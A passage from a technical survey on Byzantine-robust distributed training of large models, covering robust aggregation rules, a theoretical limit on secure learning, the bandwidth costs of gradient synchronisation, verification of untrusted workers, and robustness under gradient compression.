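| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Bucketing was sometimes better than mixing against a particular attack. With the geometric median, for example, bucketing reached 91% accuracy against reversed gradients, compared with 86% for mixing. But an operator cannot choose the attack, so the worst case matters more. Even with mixing, the highest worst-case accuracy was 19 points below the 98% that averaging reached without attackers. These figures are the highest test accuracies at any point in training, so the final models may have been worse.

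In a harder test on CIFAR-10, two of 17 workers attacked using the small constant shift of Baruch and colleagues. When the workers' data differed moderately, bucketing combined with either kind of median ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while mixing did much better.

### The case against large models

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) take these limits much further, arguing that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. Such models learn from text written by millions of people, some of them malicious. The models have enormous numbers of parameters and memorise much of their data. Honest users also differ so much that one can often identify an author from a short text.

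The argument is that estimating a mean is a special case of learning. Suppose user i's loss is ‖θ − xᵢ‖², where θ is the model and xᵢ is a vector computed from the user's data. The model with the lowest total loss is then the mean of the xᵢ, so an algorithm that could learn securely from any users could also estimate any mean securely. If secure mean estimation is impossible in general, so is secure learning.

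They then prove a limit for means. Let there be N users, f of them malicious, and let every vector have length at most Δ. Let u be any vector of length 1. Suppose that N − f users send −Δu and f users send +Δu. There are two possible explanations:

- The f users who sent +Δu are malicious. All honest users sent −Δu, so the honest mean is −Δu.
- The f malicious users are among those who sent −Δu. The honest users are then N − 2f who sent −Δu and f who sent +Δu, and their mean is −Δu + (2f/(N − f)) · Δu.

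The two means are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. The algorithm receives the same vectors either way and must give the same output, or the same distribution of outputs if it uses randomness. Any single output is at least half that distance from one of the two means. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a squared error below

(f/(N − f))² · Δ².

This is the two-group example in another form. With five zeros and two ones, the honest mean could be 0 or 2/5, so any output is at least 1/5 away from one of them.

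The proof is correct, and it holds for any algorithm. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate it with a model of 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, and conclude that the squared error cannot be made smaller than 10⁶. The number of parameters d does not appear in the bound. It enters through a further assumption, that Δ grows like √d, which amounts to a typical size of about 1 for each entry of a user's vector. Then Δ is 10⁶ and Δ² is 10¹², and multiplying by (1/1,000)² gives 10⁶. (The theorem as they state it includes a factor of one half, which would give 500,000, but their proof supports the larger figure.)

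A squared error of 10⁶ is a millionth of Δ², so the error has length 1,000, or 0.1% of the radius Δ. If it were spread evenly over all the parameters, each entry would be wrong by 0.001, compared with a typical size of 1. A smaller model with the same share of malicious users would have the same relative error. If the server scaled every vector down to length 1, the limit on the squared error would be one millionth for a model of any size.

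Even a simple rule can come close to this limit. If all vectors have length at most Δ, f malicious users can move a plain average by at most 2fΔ/N, about twice the unavoidable error. In practice, averaging fails when a malicious user can send a vector of unlimited length, which clipping prevents.

### Absolute and relative error

For a single training step, the relative error matters. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies every gradient by 1,000 and every squared error by a million, but dividing the learning rate by 1,000 cancels the effect on training. One therefore can't tell how much an absolute figure such as 10⁶ matters to a step without knowing the scale of the gradients.

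However, the error should be compared with the length of the honest mean g rather than with Δ. An error of 0.1% of Δ is harmless when users' gradients largely agree, because g may then be nearly as long as Δ. When the gradients largely cancel, g can be a thousandth of Δ or less, so the error can be as long as g and reverse its direction. Since g shrinks towards zero near a solution, every run with lasting differences between users eventually reaches a region where the error can do this, and the attackers can decide where in that region training ends.

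The absolute error matters for the finished model when its size directly determines the harm. With the loss ‖θ − xᵢ‖², a squared distance of 10⁶ from the honest mean raises the average honest loss by exactly 10⁶. For a language model, the effect of the same distance depends on how strongly the loss curves in the direction of the error, which the theorem does not cover. An error of length 1,000 could be negligible if spread across a trillion parameters but disastrous if concentrated in one. The theorem allows the concentrated error because u can point along a single parameter, but honest users would then have to differ by two million in that parameter, which does not fit the assumption that typical entries are about 1.

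The example of one malicious user in a thousand is therefore weak evidence that security requires a large loss of accuracy. The argument is stronger when more users are malicious. The unavoidable error is 11% of Δ if 10% of users are malicious, and 43% if 30% are. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call one in a thousand extremely optimistic and point out that Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019.

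They also point out that even a very large model can't make G zero by fitting everyone's data, because users may continue the same words differently. Some would complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams. No model can predict both answers with certainty from the same words, so some disagreement remains at any solution.

### Shuffling the data

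The theorem treats each user as a separate source of vectors. In a company's own data centre, shuffling lets all workers draw from the same pool, so their expected gradients are equal, G and B are zero, and only sampling noise remains. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning from matching data can be made secure if most participants are honest and each has enough data. If each worker instead keeps a fixed random share of the pool, small differences between their expected gradients remain, but these shrink as the shares grow.

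Shuffling can also work in some open projects. Karimireddy and colleagues mention volunteer computing, where the server may hold the whole data set. The organiser can then send random examples to volunteers who lend only their machines. A hostile volunteer may ignore the examples, but the honest volunteers' gradients will match.

Shuffling the data protects against bad workers but not against malicious authors, because it spreads their text across all the workers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are mainly concerned with such authors, so shuffling does not refute their argument. With shuffled data, though, their theorem does not rule out detecting a faulty worker in a data centre.

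### Giving several workers the same data

Where complete shuffling is impractical, a server that holds the data can give each part of it to several workers. This is the idea of gradient coding, which *DRACO* used to recover the exact gradient from 2f + 1 copies of every computation. Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, accept an approximate gradient in return for fewer copies:

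1. Divide the data into M subsets and give r of them to each worker, so that all pairs of workers have equally many subsets in common.
2. In each round, every worker computes the gradient of each subset it holds.
3. The worker divides each of these gradients by the number of workers that hold the subset, adds up the results and sends the sum.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the sums.

Honest workers send similar vectors when they compute them partly from the same data. Suppose there are seven subsets, five with gradient 0 and two with gradient 1. Seven workers can each hold three subsets so that any two workers share exactly one. One worker then holds both subsets with gradient 1 and sends 2/3, four workers hold one of them and send 1/3, and two workers hold neither and send 0. Krum with f = 2 returns 1/3, close to the true mean of 2/7, whereas it returned 0 when each worker held only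 one subset. The average squared distance of the workers' vectors from their mean falls by a factor of 4.5. Bucketing can raise the share of Byzantine inputs, but this method does not.

This takes three times as much computation, compared with five times for exact recovery with two Byzantine workers. Li and colleagues prove that the remaining error falls as workers hold more subsets. They also allow the set of Byzantine workers to change every round, which would make a defence based on each worker's history useless.

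Still, a server that can hand out copies of its data can often shuffle it too. With shuffled data, tripling each worker's batch takes the same computation as tripling the copies, but it divides the noise variance by three and uses new examples instead of repeated ones. Redundant assignment is therefore most useful when devices must keep fixed subsets that differ from one another.

Hospitals that are not allowed to share patient records can use neither remedy. Their gradients will keep differing, and their models can drift further apart if they take many local steps between exchanges. An error of order (f/n) · G² remains possible under any aggregation rule, and it falls only if fewer participants are Byzantine or the honest ones hold more similar data.

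## Why synchronising gradients becomes the bottleneck, and what robust rules add

Workers have to exchange their gradients at every step before an aggregation rule can combine them. For the small image classifiers in the early experiments, a gradient is a few megabytes and takes little time to send. For a model with 400 billion parameters, it is 800 GB at two bytes per number, and the exchange takes a fraction of a second or several hours, depending on the network. Most robust rules also need information that the usual method of exchange does not provide.

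### Ring all-reduce

If each of 100 workers sent its whole gradient to all the others, every worker would receive 79 TB per step. Ring all-reduce avoids this by passing partial sums around a ring, in which each worker sends only to the next one. With four workers, it goes as follows:

1. Each worker cuts its gradient into four slices of 200 GB.
2. Each worker sends a different slice to its neighbour. The neighbour adds its own values for that slice and passes the sum on in the next round.
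3. After three rounds, each worker has the complete sum for one slice.
4. The workers pass the complete sums around the ring for three more rounds, until everyone has all four.

Each worker sends six slices, or 1.2 TB. With n workers, there are 2(n − 1) rounds and each slice is 1/n of the gradient, so each worker sends

2 · (n − 1)/n · 800 GB.

This is 1.58 TB for 100 workers and stays below 1.6 TB for any number of workers, but a parameter server's traffic grows in proportion to n.

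A 400 Gbit/s link carries 50 GB per second, so sending 1.6 TB over it takes 32 seconds. With 128 of these links in parallel, it takes 0.25 seconds. Over a good home connection of 1 Gbit/s, it takes about 3.6 hours.

### Why data centres cope

The 128 parallel links are possible because each worker is a group of accelerators. Sharding gives each accelerator a part of the parameters and the matching part of the gradient. With 128 accelerators per worker, each gradient part is 6.25 GB. The first accelerators of all the workers hold the same part, so they form one ring. The second accelerators form another, and so on. All 128 rings run at once, and each accelerator sends only 12.5 GB.

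Sharding can also extend across workers. Normally, every worker stores a full copy of the optimizer's running averages and applies the same update. With sharding, each worker can store the averages for only one slice of the parameters, update that slice and send the new parameters to the others. The traffic stays the same, because an all-reduce already first gives each worker the summed gradient for one slice and then distributes the results.

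Data centres can also overlap communication with computation. A worker computes the gradients of the last layers first. The accelerators can start summing these while still computing the gradients of earlier layers, so communication delays a step only if it outlasts the remaining computation.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, estimated how much bandwidth large models need when workers synchronise at every step. They simulated three models, with computing times derived from the number of operations. The last two columns give the bandwidth at which accelerators would spend 50% or 95% of their time computing:

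| Model | Parameters | Computing time per step | Gbit/s for 50% | Gbit/s for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-style model | 10 billion | 0.8 s | 105 | 222 |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 26 s | 127 | 324 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 20 s | 324 | 687 |

The 10-billion-parameter model needs almost as much bandwidth as Llama 3, which is 40 times larger, because its steps are much shorter. The bandwidth a model needs depends on the size of its gradient relative to its computing time. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its computing time is short for its size.

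These simulated figures may be too low for a run with many workers. If computing takes up half of Llama 3's step, the step lasts 52 seconds. In that time, a 127 Gbit/s link carries about 820 GB, or roughly one gradient. Each worker sends exactly one gradient when the ring has two workers, but almost two when the ring is large. A worker in a large ring would therefore need about 250 Gbit/s, even if communication overlapped perfectly with computing. A data-centre worker with 128 fast links has about 200 times that bandwidth.

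### Why internet links do not

The next table shows how much of the time the accelerators would spend computing if communication did not overlap with it, using the same 26-second step for a model of 400 billion parameters. Two of the rates are the highest that Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues (2025) reached over the public internet in *Prime Collective Communications Library*: 45 Gbit/s within western Europe and 25 Gbit/s across North America and Europe. Their software opens several connections in parallel to use long-distance links fully.

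| Bandwidth per worker | Time to send 1.6 TB | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 400 Gbit/s | 0.25 s | 99% |
| 400 Gbit/s | 32 s | 45% |
| 45 Gbit/s | 4.7 min | 8% |
| 25 Gbit/s | 8.5 min | 5% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 3.6 hours | 0.2% |

Overlapping communication with computation would not help much in the last three cases, because the computation takes far less time than the communication. Training over the internet therefore depends on compressing gradients or synchronising less often.

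Internet links also vary in speed and reliability. A ring is only as fast as its slowest link, so the software measures the bandwidth between workers and looks for a fast way to order them, which is a version of the travelling-salesman problem. If a worker disappears during an all-reduce, the software cancels the operation so that the others can retry without it. By contrast, according to *Garfield*, PyTorch's collective operations block indefinitely if a process crashes or the network fails.

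Keiblinger and colleagues also compare hashes (short fingerprints) of each worker's parameters to check that all workers have the same ones. This finds a worker whose copy has drifted, but it cannot detect a false gradient, because every worker applies the same corrupted average and their parameters still match.

### Krum and the median need individual gradients

All-reduce is efficient because it combines workers' values as they pass through the network, but this destroys information that robust rules use. If two workers send 1 and 9, their sum is 10, the same as if both had sent 5. Computing a median requires the separate values, and Krum uses the distances between them. Ring all-reduce also makes dishonesty hard to trace, because any worker can alter the partial sum that passes through it.

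The obvious remedy, a central server that receives every gradient, needs a lot of bandwidth and memory. With 100 workers, the server would receive 80 TB per step, which takes about 27 minutes over one 400 Gbit/s link or 12.5 seconds over 128 such links. It would also need 80 TB of memory to hold the gradients, as much as 1,000 accelerators with 80 GB each. The workers' links are almost idle while the server receives the gradients.

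Removing the server does not help if every worker applies the rule to complete gradients, because each worker then takes on the load the server had. *Garfield* reports that this peer-to-peer arrangement does not scale, whereas training with a parameter server does.

### One slice for each worker

The workers can instead share the server's job, with each of them aggregating one slice of the gradient:

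1. Each of the 100 workers cuts its gradient into 100 slices of 8 GB.
2. It sends the first slice to worker 1, the second to worker 2, and so on.
3. Each worker now has 100 versions of one slice and applies the aggregation rule to them.
4. It sends the result to all the others.

Each worker sends 99 slices, or 792 GB, in the second step and another 792 GB in the last step, for a total of 1.58 TB, the same as in a ring all-reduce. If the rule is plain averaging, this procedure is called butterfly all-reduce. It takes only two rounds of messages, compared with 198 for a ring of 100 workers, which helps on networks with long delays. At 0.1 seconds per round, delays add about 20 seconds to the ring all-reduce and 0.2 seconds to the butterfly.

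The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean work unchanged in this layout, because they treat each coordinate separately. Krum needs distances between whole gradients, but a squared distance is a sum over coordinates. The squared distance between (1, 2) and (4, 6), for example, is 3² + 4² = 25. Each slice owner can therefore compute its slice's part of every squared distance, and the workers can add up the parts with a small all-reduce. With 100 workers there are only 4,950 distances, or about 20 KB of data. Every worker then computes the same scores and selects the same gradient, and each owner sends out its slice of that gradient.

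Most other rules that treat gradients as whole vectors can work from just a table of inner products between the gradients, which the owners can compute in the same way. Multi-Krum, minimum-diameter averaging and Bulyan's first stage need only the distances between gradients, which the table gives. The usual algorithm for the geometric median repeatedly improves a weighted average of the received vectors, and the table also gives the distance from any such average to each vector.

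Krum needs little arithmetic compared with the rest of training. With 100 workers, computing the distances between gradients takes each worker about 6 × 10¹³ operations. Computing a gradient on 160,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷, over 6,000 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

### What slicing still costs

In a ring, a worker adds each incoming slice to its own and can then discard the incoming slice. A slice owner that computes a median needs all 100 versions of a value at once. If the owner waits for complete slices, it stores another 792 GB, about as much as a second gradient, or about 6 GB on each of 128 accelerators. The owner can reduce this memory use by processing the slice in small pieces.

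Krum can also process gradients in pieces, since the owner only has to keep the running distances. But by the time Krum selects a gradient, the owner no longer has its slice of it, so the worker that sent the gradient has to send it again. If the workers pass it along a chain, each sends about 800 GB, so the total is still about 1.6 TB per worker. Multi-Krum averages many gradients, which takes a full all-reduce after the selection and brings the total to about 2.4 TB per worker, 50% more than ordinary averaging.

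Krum also allows less overlap between aggregation and gradient computation. A median for the last layers can proceed while workers are still computing gradients for the earlier ones, and *Garfield* uses PyTorch's layer-by-layer access to gradients to do this where possible. Krum can't update any parameter until it has the complete distances between the workers' gradients, which depend on every layer.

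The loss is larger when some links are much slower than others. With ordinary averaging, workers at one site can sum their gradients and send only the result over the slow link. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over ten sites. With hierarchical summation, each site sends a total of 1.44 TB to the others. For a median, each of the site's ten workers must send an 8 GB slice to each of the 90 workers elsewhere, a total of 7.2 TB. Sending the site's results once to each other site adds 0.72 TB, bringing the total to 7.9 TB, 5.5 times as much as with summation.

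Some data-centre switches can also add the gradients passing through them. Each worker then sends its gradient once and receives the total, which halves the traffic compared with a ring. A switch that can only add gradients cannot compute their median.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), however, computes a median from sums. For a given number p, each worker reports 1 if its value is at most p and 0 otherwise. If the reports add up to more than half the number of workers, the median is at most p; otherwise it is higher. Each query halves the range in which the median can lie.

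For example, suppose seven workers have the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10. Only three values are at most 1.0, so the median is higher than 1.0. Four are at most 1.1, so the median is at most 1.1. A Byzantine worker has only one vote per query, however extreme its value.

A hierarchy can sum counts as easily as gradients, but each query needs a count for every coordinate. With one byte per count, 16 queries on a 400-billion-parameter model would require each worker to send 12.8 TB in a ring, eight times as much as averaging. With ten sites, hierarchical counting would send less data between sites than slicing only if each site had more than about 15 workers.

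Touat and colleagues designed their method for a different problem, where huge numbers of participants want to keep their gradients private. Small committees arranged in a tree add up the counts under encryption-like protection, with added noise for differential privacy. The method tolerates Byzantine workers if they make up less than a quarter of the total. In experiments with up to a million participants, the busiest participant sent nearly a thousand times less data than in the closest competing design. In earlier private designs without a server, traffic per participant grew at least in proportion to the number of participants.

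### When slice owners lie

Slicing also removes the trusted server. Every worker aggregates part of the gradient, so a Byzantine worker can ignore the rule and return anything for its own slice. With 100 workers, a single attacker fully controls 1% of the parameters, which is enough to ruin the model.

A lying owner can do even more damage with Krum. If it reports an enormous partial distance between every pair of honest workers, their scores become so large that Krum selects a colluding worker, giving the attackers control of the entire gradient. Although Krum's result is easy to check against the selected worker's original slice, the partial distances used to select that worker are hard to check.

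Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, address this problem without trusting any worker. They assume that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, that these stay the same throughout the run, and that all workers can access the whole training set. A public random seed determines each worker's batch, so anyone can recompute anyone else's gradient. One step works as follows:

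1. Each worker computes its gradient, cuts it into slices and publishes a hash of each slice. It can't change a slice afterwards without everyone noticing.
2. The workers send the slices to their owners, who check them against the hashes.
3. Each owner combines the versions of its slice by centered clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
4. The workers jointly draw a random number, which determines a random direction and selects a few workers as validators.
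5. The workers use the random direction to test every owner's result.
6. Each validator recomputes another worker's gradient and checks what that worker published.

The test uses a property of centered clipping. If the owner repeats the procedure until its result x stops changing, the clipped differences between the received vectors and x sum to zero. With the seven values above and a clipping radius of 0.5, x is 1.2. The five honest values differ from it by −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0, which sum to −1, and the two values of 10 contribute 0.5 each. If the owner returned 1.0 instead, the clipped differences would sum to 1.

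For a slice with billions of entries, the workers can't exchange all of their clipped differences without losing the advantage of slicing, so each worker publishes only the inner product of its difference with the random direction. These numbers add up to zero if the differences add up to the zero vector, and almost certainly don't otherwise. The owner has to publish the hash of its result before the workers draw the direction, because an owner who knew the direction in advance could choose an error perpendicular to it.

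To draw a number that nobody can control, each worker picks a random string and publishes its hash. The workers wait until all the hashes are public before revealing their strings and combining them. A worker that refuses to reveal its string faces a ban.

A lying owner and its accomplices can still publish false inner products that make the sum zero. Validators check for this and for false gradients. If a validator reports a worker, all the others repeat the disputed computation. They ban the accused if the report is right and the accuser if it is wrong, so attackers cannot use false accusations to remove honest workers. An attacker might also send bad data to just one worker, who cannot prove it. That worker can have the attacker removed, but must leave the run too. If seven of 16 workers are Byzantine, removing both lowers the Byzantine share from 44% to 43%.

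With n workers, all these checks need about n² additional numbers per worker, whatever the size of the model. For 100 workers, that is about 10,000 numbers, compared with 400 billion in the gradient.

### Why occasional checks are enough

Clipping limits the damage false gradients can do in one step, and validation limits how many steps attackers can send them. With 16 workers, seven of them attacking, and one validator, the chance that the validator is honest and checks an attacker is about 26% per step. Bans are a form of memory, so the lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for rules without memory does not apply.

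Gorbunov and colleagues proved that, up to constants, the number of steps needed to reach an expected squared gradient length of ε² is at most

LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀s²/(nε⁴) + n²δs²/(mε²).

Here L is the smoothness constant, Δ₀ the initial loss minus its minimum, s the gradient noise, δ the Byzantine share and m the number of validators per step. Only the last term depends on the attackers. Halving ε multiplies that term by 4 and the noise term before it by 16, so for a small enough ε the attackers no longer affect the rate. That ε may be very small, though. With 100 workers, 10% of them Byzantine, and one validator, the last term is smaller than the noise term only when ε² is below LΔ₀/100,000.

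The proof also assumes that the noise is spread fairly evenly over the slices and that very large errors are rare. The researchers note that the second assumption is unrealistic for some language tasks, including training BERT. For these tasks, they analysed a version with clipped gradients, but only for convex losses.

In their experiments, seven of 16 workers attacked while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With stronger clipping, one validator was enough against every attack except the small constant shift of Baruch and colleagues, which required two. The workers usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps. Centered clipping and the two kinds of median, each with a trusted server but no validators, failed against most attacks.

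The largest test used 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, to train ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters. Four validators per step were enough to ban all 31 in 100 to 150 steps, and the training loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. The test was run once for each of two attacks.

Validation added the most overhead. A validator does not compute a gradient of its own, so using two of 16 workers as validators takes up an eighth of the computing capacity. Centered clipping added much less. With 16 workers training ALBERT-large, a full step took 28.6 seconds, and clipping took 0.36 to 0.94 seconds on a CPU or 0.04 to 0.09 seconds on a GPU, depending on the number of iterations.

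With a model of 400 billion parameters, an honest worker could fail the hash check, a problem that did not arise in these tests. Changing a single bit of the gradient changes the hash completely, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Validators would need software and hardware that exactly reproduce another worker's computation across all 128 of its accelerators.

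The scheme also requires shared data, so hospitals with private records cannot use it, but it suits volunteers who lend their machines to train on public text. For volunteer runs, Gorbunov and colleagues suggest a probation period to stop banned attackers from returning under new names. A newcomer's gradients don't count until randomly chosen validators have approved a set number of them, and one failed check means a ban. If an attacker splits one machine's time equally between two identities that each need ten approvals, each identity survives with probability 1/1,024. The attacker would do better to work honestly under one name. Gorbunov and colleagues present probation as a heuristic, and their convergence proof covers only a fixed group of workers.

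### What early systems measured

In 2019, Damaskinos and colleagues reported overheads of 19% for Multi-Krum and 43% for Bulyan on a neural network with 1.75 million parameters. They used 19 workers and one trusted server, connected by 10 Gbit/s Ethernet and without graphics cards. At four bytes per number, the server received about 133 MB per step, around 600,000 times less than the 80 TB it would receive from 100 workers training a model with 400 billion parameters.

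In this setting, aggregation took 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum, 35% with the median and 52% with Bulyan. Damaskinos and colleagues expected these shares to fall for larger and more complex models, and Multi-Krum and Bulyan did scale better with ResNet-50, whose gradients take much longer to compute. The shares fall when each worker does more computation per parameter, as language-model workers do when they process many thousands of tokens per step. A larger model alone would not lower them, because the work of aggregation also grows with the number of parameters.

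The same system could use its robust rule to speed up communication. TCP, the standard internet protocol, resends lost packets and slows down when it detects losses. Damaskinos and colleagues switched eight of the 19 workers to a protocol that ignores losses and used Multi-Krum to handle the damaged gradients. When the network dropped 10% of packets, training reached 30% accuracy more than six times faster than with ordinary TensorFlow. But the rule could tolerate at most eight Byzantine workers, so using eight lossy links left no protection against real attackers.

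*Garfield* tested larger models a year later, from 79,510 to 128.8 million parameters. It also replicated the server, so that training could tolerate a Byzantine server as well as Byzantine workers. Every worker must then send its gradient to several servers, and the servers exchange their models. Protecting against Byzantine servers added 53% overhead compared with protecting only against Byzantine workers. Communication accounted for more than 75% of the total overhead and robust aggregation for only 11%. The overhead depended more on the number of machines than on the size of the model.

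The largest of these models is still about 3,000 times smaller than one with 400 billion parameters. The results on aggregation speed may carry over better than this gap suggests, because each accelerator aggregates only a small slice of the gradient. With 100 workers of 128 accelerators each, every accelerator would aggregate 100 vectors of about 31 million numbers. *Garfield* timed its rules on a graphics card with vectors of 10 million numbers. Averaging fewer than 15 of them took about 8 milliseconds, and the median took almost the same time.

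## Sending less data without losing robustness

Even with plain averaging, a model with 400 billion parameters requires about 1.6 TB of traffic per worker at every step. Workers on internet links therefore have to send fewer bits per number, leave out some numbers, or communicate less often. Each of these changes the vectors that the aggregation rule receives, which can break the assumptions behind its guarantee.

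### One vote per coordinate

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, reduced every number to a single bit:

1. Each worker computes its gradient and sends only the sign of each entry.
2. In each coordinate, the server counts the signs and returns the one in the majority.
3. Each worker moves every parameter by the learning rate γ in the direction opposite to the majority sign.

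For a model with 400 billion parameters, the signs of one worker's gradient take up 50 GB. If the workers replace the server by each aggregating one slice of the gradient, each worker sends about 100 GB per step instead of 1.6 TB. Over a 1 Gbit/s link, that takes 13 minutes instead of 3.6 hours.

A Byzantine worker has one vote per coordinate, however large the values it sends. When the two attackers in the seven-worker example send −1 and −11, they are outvoted five to two. With an odd number of workers, the majority sign is the sign of the coordinate-wise median, so the vote gives the wrong direction wherever the median and the mean have different signs. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient entry that is 50 with probability 10% and −1 otherwise. Its mean is 4.1, but on average nine in ten workers vote for the wrong direction.

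The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the noise in each coordinate is symmetric and has a single peak. The gradient noise for three randomly chosen weights of a small image classifier roughly fit this assumption, and larger batches make the noise more symmetric. But when workers hold different data, the vote can be wrong even without noise. If five workers' true gradients are −0.1 and two workers' are 1, the mean is 0.21 but the vote is negative.

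The vote also does not satisfy the (α, f) criterion, because its output has the same length regardless of the gradient's length. In a model with one parameter and a gradient of 100, a correct vote outputs 1, so its inner product with the gradient is 100, while condition (i) with α = 30° requires at least 5,000. The convergence proofs instead bound how often the vote is wrong in each coordinate.

Bernstein and colleagues proved convergence when fewer than half of the workers are faulty, but only for faults that multiply a worker's own gradient by factors chosen in advance. This covers a worker that reverses its gradient, but not colluders who adapt to the honest votes. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, extended the analysis to colluders who know the true gradient. Their worst attack is to vote for the wrong sign everywhere.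 If a share δ of the workers does this and each honest worker is right with probability p, the average share of correct votes is (1 − δ)p. This must exceed one half, so

δ < 1 − 1/(2p).

The limit on the share of Byzantine workers is one half if honest workers always vote correctly, 17% if they do so 60% of the time, and 7% at 54%. Honest workers are right 54% of the time when the noise is normally distributed and ten times as large as the gradient entry. The theorem therefore includes a noise condition for each coordinate, and the tolerated share falls to zero near a stationary point. Losing a vote does little harm where the gradient entry is small, since the parameter moves only by γ, but a large model has many such coordinates.

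Momentum helps here too. In experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, workers sent the signs of their momentums. With β = 0.9, momentum makes the noise 4.4 times smaller. In the last example, this raises the limit from 7% to 25%, as long as the gradient changes little over the rounds being averaged.

In tests with seven machines, three of which sent reversed signs, ResNet-50 still learned to classify ImageNet photographs but needed a lower learning rate to train stably. Without attackers, training took about 25% less time than with a standard all-reduce library, at slightly lower accuracy. Mengoli and colleagues trained on MNIST with 27 workers. With batches of 64 images, training failed when more than a third of the workers were Byzantine, while with batches of 512 it withstood 48% Byzantine workers. They ran each setting only once and leave open how the vote performs for very large models.

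### Why compression gives attackers cover

Sparsification sends only some of a gradient's entries. In one common version, each worker chooses k of the d entries at random, and the server multiplies them by d/k and fills the other places with zeros. If the gradient is (3, 4) and k is 1, the server reconstructs either (6, 0) or (0, 8). These average to the true gradient, but each is 5 away from it. In general, the expected squared error for a gradient g is

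(d/k − 1) · ‖g‖².

Two honest workers with identical gradients can therefore end up with vectors 10 apart, which lets attackers send false vectors without standing out. Larger batches do not remove this difference, because it comes from the choice of entries. With eleven workers, two of them Byzantine, η² in the 2017 proof for Krum is about 36, so the noise condition requires d/k to be less than about 1.03, which means workers could leave out less than 3% of the entries.

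The coordinate-wise median fails if each worker sends only a random 10% of its entries, because most of the values in almost every coordinate are then zero, which makes the median zero.

Quantisation, which rounds numbers to a few possible values, adds similar noise when the rounding is random. Bernstein and colleagues describe the coarsest form of QSGD, a quantisation method. Each gradient entry gᵢ becomes its sign with probability |gᵢ|/‖g‖ and zero otherwise, and the result is multiplied by ‖g‖. For a gradient with a trillion entries of equal size, about a million would remain nonzero, and the noise would be 1,000 times as long as the gradient.

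### Shared masks and momentum

Honest workers with equal gradients send equal vectors if they all leave out the same entries. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, built a method called RoSDHB on this idea. The masking still makes each round's update noisy, but the noise no longer gives attackers cover when honest gradients agree, and momentum averages it over many rounds:

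1. The server sends the current parameters and a mask that selects k random coordinates. A shared random seed can replace the mask.
2. Each honest worker computes the gradient on all its data and sends the k selected entries. A Byzantine worker can send any k numbers.
3. The server multiplies the entries by d/k and sets the others to zero.
4. It updates a separate momentum for each worker with the resulting vector.
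5. It applies an (f, κ)-robust rule to the momentums and updates the parameters.

The proof assumes a smooth average loss, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity and κB² ≤ 1/7. For 39 workers, nine of them Byzantine, this means that B² can be at most 0.33, even with the best possible rule. If the method returns the parameters from a randomly chosen round among T, the expected squared length of the honest gradient there is at most

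45Δ₀/(γT(1 − κB²)) + 216κG²/(1 − κB²),

where Δ₀ is the initial loss minus its minimum. The second term is the error that remains when workers hold different data, and compression does not increase it.

Compression instead affects the number of rounds. The theorem allows a learning rate γ of at most k/(23,200·dL), where L is the smoothness constant, so the first term grows in proportion to d/k. Sending a tenth of the entries may take ten times as many rounds, which would leave the total traffic unchanged. So the theorem shows that compression need not weaken the final guarantee, but it doesn't show that compression saves any data over a whole run. Its constants are also far from practice. When a tenth of the entries are sent, the prescribed momentum averages over at least about 19,000 rounds, while the MNIST experiments lasted 250.

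In those experiments, ten honest workers and up to nine attackers trained a network of about 12,000 parameters, with the trimmed mean as the robust rule. The researchers also trained ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, a 2024 method that uses variance reduction. In Byz-DASHA-PAGE, a worker compresses a correction to the server's current estimate instead of its whole gradient, so the compression noise shrinks as the corrections get smaller.

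With one or three attackers sending reversed gradients, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy on MNIST when workers sent at most a tenth of their entries, while Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB reached over 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44%. When workers sent 30% of their entries on MNIST, RoSDHB reached the same accuracy as Byz-DASHA-PAGE with 89% fewer transmitted numbers. Attacks slowed RoSDHB more when workers sent fewer entries.

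Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Byz-DASHA-PAGE has a better theoretical dependence on compression when there are many workers and few attackers. But the method needs an extra assumption about how differently the honest workers' gradients change, and each worker stores four full-length vectors instead of two.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for a very large model, because the server has to keep a separate momentum for every worker between rounds. Even if slice owners divided these momenta among themselves, each worker would have to store another 800 GB for a model with 400 billion parameters. The theory also covers only exact gradients, computed on all of a worker's data, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiments used mini-batches.

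### Many local steps between exchanges

DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication training) has workers train separately for many steps before they synchronise. One round works as follows:

1. All workers start from the same parameters w.
2. Each takes H steps on its own data with an ordinary optimizer, usually AdamW, without communicating.
3. Worker i, now at parameters wᵢ, computes its pseudo-gradient w − wᵢ.
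4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients with an all-reduce.
5. A second, outer optimizer treats the average as a gradient and updates w. It is usually SGD with Nesterov momentum.

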